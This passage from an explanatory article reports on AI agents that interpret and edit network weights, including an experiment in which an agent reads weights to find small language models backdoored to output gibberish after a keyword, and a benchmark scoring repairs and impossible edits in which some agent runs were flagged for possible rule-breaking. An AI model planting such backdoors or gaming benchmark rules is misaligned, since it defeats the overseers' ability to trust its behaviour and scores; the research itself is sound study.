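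Those neurons have precise labels because Astra chose what each one does. The approach works less well for tasks that are hard to write down as rules. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits reached about 50 per cent accuracy. Simply matching each image to the most similar average digit reached 82 per cent, and a trained network of the same size reached 97 per cent.

Astra also did worse at explaining weights that came from training. Goworek and colleagues trained small language models to produce gibberish after a certain keyword, then asked Astra to pick out the altered model by reading the weights without running any code. It succeeded in all ten attempts when the harmful examples had been mixed in throughout training. When they came only at the end, it succeeded in seven of ten, which could be luck, and it usually claimed wrongly that the model had learned to stop early. It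 never identified the keyword in either case. Detecting unusual weights takes much less understanding than explaining what they do, and repairing the model requires both.

### Repairs and impossible edits under stricter rules

Agents that can test many candidates may succeed by trial and error without understanding the weights. To limit this, *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) measures how much each agent runs the model and penalises side effects. Its 42 tasks include 13 repairs and five tests of whether an agent can recognise an impossible edit.

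A repair's score starts with the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved. A loss of 10 per cent on unrelated abilities multiplies this by 0.8. An edit that achieves 60 per cent of the possible improvement with this loss therefore scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, before deductions of up to 10 per cent each for a large edit and for heavy use of the model.

| Agent | Repairs | Impossible edits |
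|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.300 | 0.491 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.187 | 0.181 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.571 | 0.260 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted only nine of the repairs and skipped four that involved reasoning loops, the kind of fault that Astra had fixed in Qwen. Opus averaged about 0.46 on the same nine, calculated from the published totals, so GPT-6.1-sol's lead is smaller than it appears in the table. Of the agents that attempted the loop repairs, only Opus (on three) and Sonnet (on one) scored above zero.

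The impossible edits test whether agents can tell a missing skill from a blocked one, which matters for the MIT result. A weight edit can remove a fault that hides a skill, as with the reasoning loops, but Marasini and colleagues assume that it can't supply complex knowledge the model never learned. The agents had to refuse such edits and attempt others that were merely hard. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what random guessing would give, so they could not make this distinction from the weights alone.

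The scores are rough. The Claude models made two attempts at each task and the other agents one. An automatic check flagged between 1 and 13 runs per agent for possible rule-breaking. Each flagged run counts as zero until a person reviews it, and nobody had yet reviewed any. The true scores may be higher, especially for DeepSeek (13 of 42 runs flagged) and Opus (11 of 77). For about half of the 42 tasks, the solution that Marasini and colleagues used to show that the task is possible relied on methods unavailable to the agents, such as gradients. A low score on those tasks may therefore mean that weights and a few test runs do not contain enough information to find the repair.
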